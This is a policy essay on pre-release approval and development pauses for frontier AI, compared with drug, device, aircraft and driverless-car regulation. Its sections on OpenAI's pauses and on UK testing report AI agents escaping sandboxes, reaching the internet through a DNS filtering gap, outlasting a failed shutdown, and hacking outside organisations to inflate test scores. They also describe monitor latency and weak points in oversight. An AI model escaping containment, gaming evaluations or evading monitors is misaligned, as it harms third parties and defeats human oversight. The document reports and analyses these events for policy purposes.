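Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an "FDA for AI", but *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the informal system is worse. An agency set up by Congress has to act within defined powers, decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and let companies respond and appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and the public never learned what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what later made it safe enough.

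He is right about the lack of due process, and Kessler's evidence to Congress largely supports him. He is less convincing when he concludes that companies which refuse voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the launch and received the letter anyway. The reported refusal to withdraw Fable fits his theory better, but it was not a refusal to be tested.

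Londoño also says little about how many models each system would delay. The two interventions held models back for a total of 31 days, 18 for one and 13 for the other. A statutory regime that held each of 20 models a year for 30 days would cause 600 days of delay. An informal system can therefore delay the industry less overall while treating the companies it does stop much less fairly. This comparison leaves out the harm that uncertainty does to every developer that might receive a letter and every business that depends on its models.

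Anthropic agrees with Londoño that a statute is needed, but wants it to let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bills of late 2026 would provide some of this.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and no way to check users' ages. It also cited a leak that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

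These were ordinary privacy risks, but the block makes a better natural experiment than anything that happened in 2026, because Italians lost the product while their neighbours kept it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used hourly data on more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who shared code on GitHub. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that hit every country at once, such as a fault on GitHub. For example, if Italian output fell from 10 units to 5 while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 9, the estimated effect of the block would be a loss of 4 units.

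Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. To study evasion, they compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had closely matched Italy's earlier figures. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks, such as the Tor network, was significantly higher in the real Italy. They concluded that people adapted quickly and that the disruption came largely from the effort of adapting.

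The 50% figure is less reliable than it looks. A later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the effect depended on experience. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Neither version is a good guide to how much harm a similar block would do today, because programmers now rely on AI far more heavily.

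The evasion result is probably more useful for designing release rules. People in Italy could reach ChatGPT by appearing to be in France, where it was still running. This didn't work for Fable in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. People can get around a national block on a foreign service. An order to a developer in the government's own jurisdiction can stop almost all access, but it also cuts off every other country.

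### China's filing system

China has the longest-running system for approving generative AI before release. Under its Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and make a filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company applies to a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office examines the documents, tests the service and passes the case to the national office. The service cannot properly launch until officials accept the filing, so the requirement is in practice a licence. The measures do not cover research or internal use.

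TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks for companies to test. They fall into five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A largely similar national standard replaced it in November 2025.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
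|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last row is a sensible safeguard against a model that passes by refusing everything. The third row allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too many for instructions on making a weapon. TC260-003 advises companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

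According to the Cyberspace Administration, 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, and the total reached 346 three months later. The regulator doesn't publish how many applications were rejected or abandoned, so outsiders can't calculate its refusal rate. The time taken varies. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024), an employee at another company said that its model had failed at first for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process had taken months.

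China's filing system seems to affect what chatbots say about politics. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared how Chinese and foreign models answered questions about Chinese politics and found that the Chinese models were more likely to refuse or to give short or inaccurate answers. China had other censorship laws long before the Interim Measures, so the filing system cannot explain all of the difference.

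There is less evidence of an effect on dangerous misuse. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's, and China's assessment covers a company's public service with all its filters, whereas anyone can run DeepSeek's published weights without them. Still, China's assessment tests mainly for forbidden content, so it should not be expected to catch much else.

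### Counting harm that did not happen

Delay is easy to measure because companies announce when a model goes offline and when it comes back. Evasion leaves traces in search and network data, but there is no similar record of the harm that was prevented.

The invented figures from the approval example show how much would have to be true for the Fable shutdown to pay for itself. Suppose the model brings society $10 billion of benefits a year, spread evenly. Losing it for 18 days costs

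$10 billion × 18/365 ≈ $0.5 billion.

If a disaster would do $200 billion of harm, the shutdown and the new classifier would have to cut its probability by about a quarter of a percentage point to break even. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that the reduction was much smaller, though the government may have evidence that it was larger. The absence of a disaster since then doesn't show how much they reduced the risk, because even if Fable had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, 99 out of 100 such releases would have ended well without intervention.

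The reviews may also have covered the wrong risks and come too late. In July, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so this does not prove that American officials were wrong to clear them. But those officials had mostly worried about how people might use the models, and in these tests the models chose the targets themselves. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents were evaluating an unreleased model, so a review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent it.

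CAISI could provide better evidence without waiting for a catastrophe, because it tested Fable's safeguards both before and after the new classifier was added. It could publish how many harmful requests got through in each test and how many harmless ones the safeguards blocked, while keeping the bypass itself secret. Outsiders could then at least judge whether the 18 days offline had led to a large improvement in the safeguards or a very small one.

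## What has prior approval achieved for drugs, medical devices, aircraft and driverless cars?

Medical devices provide better evidence about prior approval than AI models have so far. The FDA sorts devices into types, and over the years has moved some types to lighter review while leaving similar ones where they were. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) used these moves to estimate how review affects innovation, competition and safety.

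### Medical devices under lighter review

The FDA puts each type of device in one of three classes. A company that wants to sell a new Class III device generally needs full approval based on clinical evidence. For Class II, it usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For most Class I devices, it only has to register its facility. Device companies in one survey reported that dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II. Moving a device from Class III to Class II therefore makes the review before sale easier to pass, while moving it from Class II to Class I removes that review and leaves safety largely to conduct rules and lawsuits.

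Rogers studied twelve device types that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and a larger group that had moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. Rogers used difference-in-differences, as in the study of Italy's ChatGPT block, with three comparison groups. The first contained types that the FDA reclassified only after the period studied, and the second contained types with similar uses and risks that stayed in Class III, such as extended-wear lenses. The third, which Rogers prefers, matched each device with types that had similar records over the previous five years. The table gives the results for the third group.

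| Yearly figure for each device type | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: estimated change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (could be chance) |
| Firms patenting for the first time | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 (weak evidence) | 0.21 | −0.43 (weak evidence) |

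Patenting more than doubled after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The number of companies submitting their first device to the FDA rose by 600%, from roughly one every fourteen years to one every two. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among the most experienced. Prices of related medical procedures barely changed after this move, but fell when devices moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but that figure is a logarithmic estimate equivalent to about 27%, and it covers only 15 device types.

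On safety, Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase. This is a fair summary of the move to Class I, after which they fell, but a generous one of the move from Class III to Class II. After the second move, total serious events showed no clear change, but hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type in the preferred comparison. The other two comparisons gave similar but less certain figures. Part of the rise may reflect more people using the devices, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve types to medical procedures, too few to adjust for this.

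Rogers's main explanation for why devices became safer after review ended is liability. In the 1990s, Class II clearance gave many manufacturers a defence in court, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved mainly at larger companies, which had more to lose in a lawsuit, as Shavell's account of judgment-proof companies would predict. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not change.

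Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version, suspects that the injury records partly explain the apparent gain in safety. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, around the time many devices moved to Class I. The table's estimated fall of 1.77 hospitalisations a year must be relative to the comparison group, because the starting point was only 0.14. Reports rose in both groups, but less for the deregulated devices. If the new reporting rules affected the two groups differently, some of the apparent gain isn't real.

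Rogers found the same pattern in the 15 types for which injuries could be divided by the number of procedures, and cites the 2015 result as evidence against a reporting problem. But that result fits both explanations, because if changes in reporting had produced the earlier improvement, there would be no reason to expect another in 2015. The difference between large and small companies is harder to explain by reporting alone.

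Older types of device also did better under lighter review. Rogers estimates that moving a device type to Class II stopped making injuries more severe once the type was about 30 years old, and that for moves to Class I the age was about 63. These ages are rough, and with a different measure of injuries, the effect of age on moves to Class I could be chance. All the devices were established products that the FDA had judged suitable for lighter rules. Fiedler doubts that the Class III results would apply even to other Class III devices.

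The study therefore supports relaxing approval requirements once people know how a product fails, but it offers little evidence on whether to require approval for something new. Like these devices, frontier AI has large, visible makers that could pay for ordinary injuries, so liability might partly replace review for such harms. However, a type of device stays much the same for decades while doctors report its faults, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months.

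### Drugs after 1962

American drug law became much stricter because of thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had never approved. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, refused because there was too little evidence. Abroad, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the company had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 Americans, and the agency identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. The FDA's review had prevented sales, but the law exempted experimental use. An AI law that covered only public release would similarly miss internal deployment and private previews.

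In 1962 Congress closed much of this gap by giving the FDA control over tests on people. It also required proof from controlled trials that a drug worked, and ended automatic approval. The effect on new drugs has been disputed since. American companies introduced 233 new chemical compounds as medicines between 1957 and 1961, but only 76 between 1967 and 1971.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the supply of new drugs responded to demand, forecast how many would have appeared after 1962, and attributed the shortfall to the law. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports his estimates of the yearly effect on consumers. They saved about $100 million by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million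 from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million.

The saving depends on how many of the old drugs were useless. Peltzman's sources suggested that fewer than 10% were, but the FDA's review found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Peltzman counted only new compounds.

The larger problem is that Peltzman's method blames the law for everything else that changed after 1962. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide probably made companies and doctors more cautious, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, dealt with this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had the same science and its own thalidomide victims but did not require proof of effectiveness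 until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the American law accounts for a factor of

5.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1.

Their fuller estimates suggest that the law increased the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 times, more than a third of the total rise. They intended these estimates to be cautious, because Britain had also tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies developed drugs for the American market. But they had only two years of British figures from before 1962. Their result suggests that the law was expensive, as Peltzman argued, but that he was wrong to blame it alone.

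In 1973 the FDA told a Senate subcommittee that the flow of important new drugs had been steady for 22 years and that Americans were missing nothing of proven value. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, then compared the United States and Britain drug by drug and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff told Seidman that a single suspicious official had been able to block them. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials.

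Political pressure was part of the cause. Congress had held so many hearings on drugs the FDA should not have approved that the agency had lost count, but its commissioner could not find one about a drug it had failed to approve. An AI authority would probably face the same one-sided pressure, because its wrongful refusals would also be harder to see than its wrongful approvals.

Whether the FDA is too strict appears to depend on the disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be if regulators weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between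 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than current practice. In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated 16.6% for cirrhosis and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

These figures depend on how much harm each mistake is assumed to do, but the principle is sensible and would suit AI too. An authority could demand stronger evidence about whether a model helps people make biological weapons than about whether it gives bad legal advice. It could not calculate the right thresholds in the same way, because it would lack figures like those the drug researchers had on how many people each disease kills and how often a trial of a given size reaches the wrong conclusion.

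Regulators can also relax or speed up approval without abolishing it. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) found that after the United States eased barriers to generic drugs in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. It also found that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought very large net benefits. Mulligan adds that patients waiting for an approved treatment often use untested ones outside the FDA's control. If regulators hold back an AI model with strong safeguards, people might similarly turn to an open-weight model with none.

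Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval is workable because a drug is a fixed product with measurable risks. Frontier AI mostly lacks both features, although its largest developers are as visible as drug companies. But much of the evidence that makes drug approval possible did not exist until the law required it. The FDA credits the 1962 amendments with prompting many companies to set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time. A requirement to prove safety might similarly push AI developers to invent better tests, though there is no guarantee that such tests are possible.

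### How aircraft approval works, and how it failed

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft design, the manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its foreign equivalent. The company and the agency first agree which safety rules apply, and the agency adds special conditions for novel features the rules don't cover. They then agree how the company will prove the design meets each rule, and the company does the calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The factory and each finished aircraft also need approval. Once the design is in service, airlines report faults, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

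For a large airliner, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test this directly, since by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without an accident. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of individual parts. Suppose that a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the aircraft loses control only when two independent sensors fail in the same hour, the probability is

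10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is comfortably below the limit. If one sensor is enough to cause the accident, the probability is 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the limit.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

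The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017 as a modification of a design it first approved in 1967. As it had for decades, the agency delegated many of the checks to the manufacturer's employees, who know the aircraft better than officials do. Boeing initially described a fairly weak version of MCAS, then made it much more powerful at low speeds. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, found that the FAA had not known enough about the system to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing staff working on the agency's behalf had come under undue pressure.

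The US House Transportation Committee went further in September 2020, finding that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known of problems and had not told the agency. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down MCAS, because airlines did not want to pay for extra simulator training. It asked to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

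The FAA was also slow to withdraw its approval. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Congress then gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act for it and made it an offence to interfere with those employees' work.

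Air travel is extremely safe despite this failure, but it is hard to say how much certification has contributed. Pilot training, accident investigation and fault reporting have also improved, and no major country lets airlines fly uncertified jets, so there is no comparison group.

Aircraft approval depends on engineers understanding why parts fail, and on crashes being impossible to hide. AI developers cannot yet break a model into parts with known failure rates. They also cannot get the benefit of a second sensor by having one copy of a model watch another, because both copies may make the same mistake. The lesson about delegation applies more directly to AI, because several of the bills of late 2026 rely on outside verifiers. These verifiers would know less about a model than its developer does, and the developer could change the model after they had examined it, much as Boeing changed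 MCAS. The SAFE AI Act proposes putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would work for the public, but they too would depend on the developer to tell them what had changed.

### Driverless cars with and without a permit

American states regulate driverless cars very differently. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars with a human driver aboard, another to test them without one, and a third to deploy them. It also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Arizona has asked companies to certify that their cars meet certain conditions, but does not examine each system before it goes on the road. Until recently, Texas required no state permit and barred cities from requiring one.

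Companies have sometimes moved to avoid a permit. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without one. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the human operator, who had been looking at a phone, but listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. California's permit would not necessarily have prevented the death, since Uber obtained one in 2017, when the state mainly required insurance, trained operators and reporting.

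The Cruise case is better evidence of what a permit can do. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not showing officials the dragging.

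Cruise insisted that it had played them the whole video. A law firm it hired later found that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. For a subsidiary of General Motors, the fine was trivial compared with losing the right to operate in San Francisco. The risk of losing a permit gives a company a much stronger reason to be candid than a small fine does, if the authority is willing to suspend the permit.

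Cruise's cars kept running in Texas and Arizona after California's order, until the company paused all its driverless services two days later. California's permit system therefore protected people in other states only because Cruise chose to stop there too.

Crash records do not show whether permits make driverless cars safer. The best figures come from Waymo, whose researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. But Waymo used much the same technology in all four cities, two of which were in states without a comparable permit, so the combined figure cannot show whether permits made a difference. A better test would compare several companies on both sides of a state line, with enough serious crashes to rule out chance.

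The two approaches have since moved closer together. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless services. This is nearer to registration than to California's system, because the company mostly vouches for its own cars, but officials can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. California has looked for penalties milder than suspension. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and in 2025 the DMV proposed powers to limit a fleet's size or where and under what conditions it operates.

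Driverless cars are probably the most similar of the four products to a closed AI model. In both cases, the operator is easy to identify, can release its product in stages and can withdraw every copy within hours. The main difference is that a car's mistakes happen in public and usually injure few people at a time, so California could act after one serious accident. An AI authority could do the same for faults that first appear on a small scale, but it would get no such warning if a model's first serious failure was a catastrophe, or if a thief had already copied the weights.

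## What can a pause achieve, and what must it control?

California could look for Cruise's cars to check whether the company had obeyed the state's order. A pause in AI development is harder to check because the work happens inside data centres. People also use "pause" to mean four different things.

| Pause | Who must comply | What counts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By one company | The company itself | The training runs and tests it chooses to stop | Its own decision to resume |
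| Between model generations | One developer, or every covered developer if a law requires it | Days between finishing a model and using it to build the next | The end of the waiting period |
| By law | Every covered developer in the country | The training or development that the law defines | A date, or a condition such as new safety rules |
| International | Governments, which must control their own developers | Chips, data centres and training runs that inspectors can check | A joint decision, or one country's withdrawal |

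The US government's interventions in the summer of 2026 fit none of these rows, because they kept finished models from customers while development continued. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits and the draft SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would restrain development without a general stop.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach. On 21 July 2026 the company revealed that its agents had left a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed the work job by job and let some of it resume.

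In August, OpenAI went further and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold after that. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for pausing: early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining.

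During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky jobs so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring, and detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore misbehave for about an hour even if everything went to plan. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that it also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which research has shown does not always reflect their goals accurately.

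On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced these changes, another model escaped containment while working on a research question. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

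OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume only after validating its fixes and attacking its own defences again. It also abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to retrain that model from scratch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November, frontier training had no live internet access and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

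The first pause did some good, since the September alert came in half the target time. But OpenAI had resumed work with a hole in its network and a shutdown that didn't work, and no outsider had to agree that it was ready. The 35-second figure is also counted from the order to stop, so it leaves out the time taken to detect a problem. The August pause didn't delay sales for long, since GPT-6 Astra was released 16 days after the announcement.

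Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission, which TechSpot also mentions, that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

While the second pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". If a law required this documentation and an official had to accept it, training itself would need approval, and a developer without a convincing argument would have to stay paused.

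### A wait before the next model

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, were not asking anyone to stop yet. Mowshowitz defends this approach in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that companies and governments may be unable to coordinate when they need to if they have laid no groundwork.

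Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown in September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. In November he outlined a law with a "speed limit", which would make a developer that had finished a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

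Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. More than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

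How much a wait slows progress depends on how fast developers are moving already. If a new generation takes T days to build and the wait adds W days, the pace falls to

T ÷ (T + W)

of what it was. The table uses invented values of T, and takes 75 days as the middle of Amodei's range.

| Days to build a generation | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 7% | 29% |
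| 60 | 19% | 56% |
| 20 | 41% | 79% |

A wait therefore slows development most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei is most worried. With a 75-day wait, a developer could complete at most about five generations a year. These figures are upper limits, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait. A developer could also try to make each generation a bigger advance, or present a much stronger model as a minor update. The law would have to define "much stronger", and that definition would run into the same trouble as California's "substantially modified".

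A pause would also have to control internal use, which outsiders can't see. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same sort of access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They could check, for example, which model was writing a company's research code. Without them, outsiders would have to trust the company to observe a 14-day wait.

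Some critics object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside the company. The suspicion is fair, because a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the current ranking. But it is a better reason to let Congress decide how long a slowdown lasts than to reject one.

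### The Ban Superintelligence Act

H.R. 10538 would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI, with a permit system taking effect once the pause ends. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill in September and are promoting it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had written clear rules and review procedures. After that, laboratories would need permits from a Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that laboratories would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their physical and digital systems,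 including data centres. The secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

The personal penalties can deter where fines cannot, because executives don't want to go to prison even if their company can't pay a fine. They also give engineers a strong reason to refuse an illegal order. But penalties this severe need a clear offence, and the bill's definition of superintelligence is vague. The sponsors define it partly as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use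 has the traits they want to ban.

This could undermine the permit system. If "a broad range" means a few dozen kinds of office work, a model advanced enough to need a permit may also be illegal to build. The alternative definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the sponsors fear. But like other capability thresholds, it comes too late to govern training, and testers might struggle to apply it even to a finished model.

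The way the pause ends also gives the department's secretary a great deal of power. A secretary who opposed AI could prolong the pause by writing no rules, while one close to the industry could end it quickly with weak ones. Congress could set a final date, but then the pause might expire with no rules to replace it.

### Is there anything useful to do with the time?

People have called for a pause since at least 2023. Amodei thinks one made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

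A sceptic could use the same argument against a pause. If researchers learned little about today's models by studying weaker ones, they may learn little about the next generation by studying today's, and a pause prevents the next generation from being built. This objection is stronger against a long pause than a short one, because researchers still have much to learn from current models.

OpenAI's experience suggests a distinction between safety engineering and safety research. Engineers can isolate a network or repair a shutdown system in weeks and test whether the repair works. Nobody knows how long it will take researchers to make a model that reliably won't try to escape, or how they could prove they had succeeded. A pause of fixed length therefore suits the engineering but may end too early for the research, and a pause that lasts until researchers have that proof may never end.

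### Rivals who keep going

A company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. The table gives invented payoffs for one company.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
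| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

A company always scores one point more by continuing, so both continue and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both paused. If a law took two points from any company that continued, the bottom row would fall to 2 and −1, and pausing would be better in both columns.

The laboratories may not be in quite this position. If a company feared the race enough to value winning it alone at 2 instead of 4, it would pause as long as it was sure its rival would too. It would then need reliable inspection more than a penalty. Executives' public statements fit this version. A sceptic quoted by Scientific American had said that Elon Musk "would never slow down", but Musk later responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, though praising it did not commit him to a pause.

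Companies can't easily agree on a pause among themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. TechSpot reports that the autumn's calls for a slowdown have already helped trigger an antitrust suit. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring.

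An American law would not bind foreign developers. If the best foreign laboratory is six months behind and keeps its pace, a three-month American pause would halve the lead, and a one-year pause would put the foreign laboratory six months ahead. The United States would lose less ground if that laboratory had been learning from American models through distillation, because it would have no new models to copy during the pause. Amodei sees the risk of losing the lead as a reason to keep chips from authoritarian states while seeking an agreement with them.

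### The jump when a pause ends

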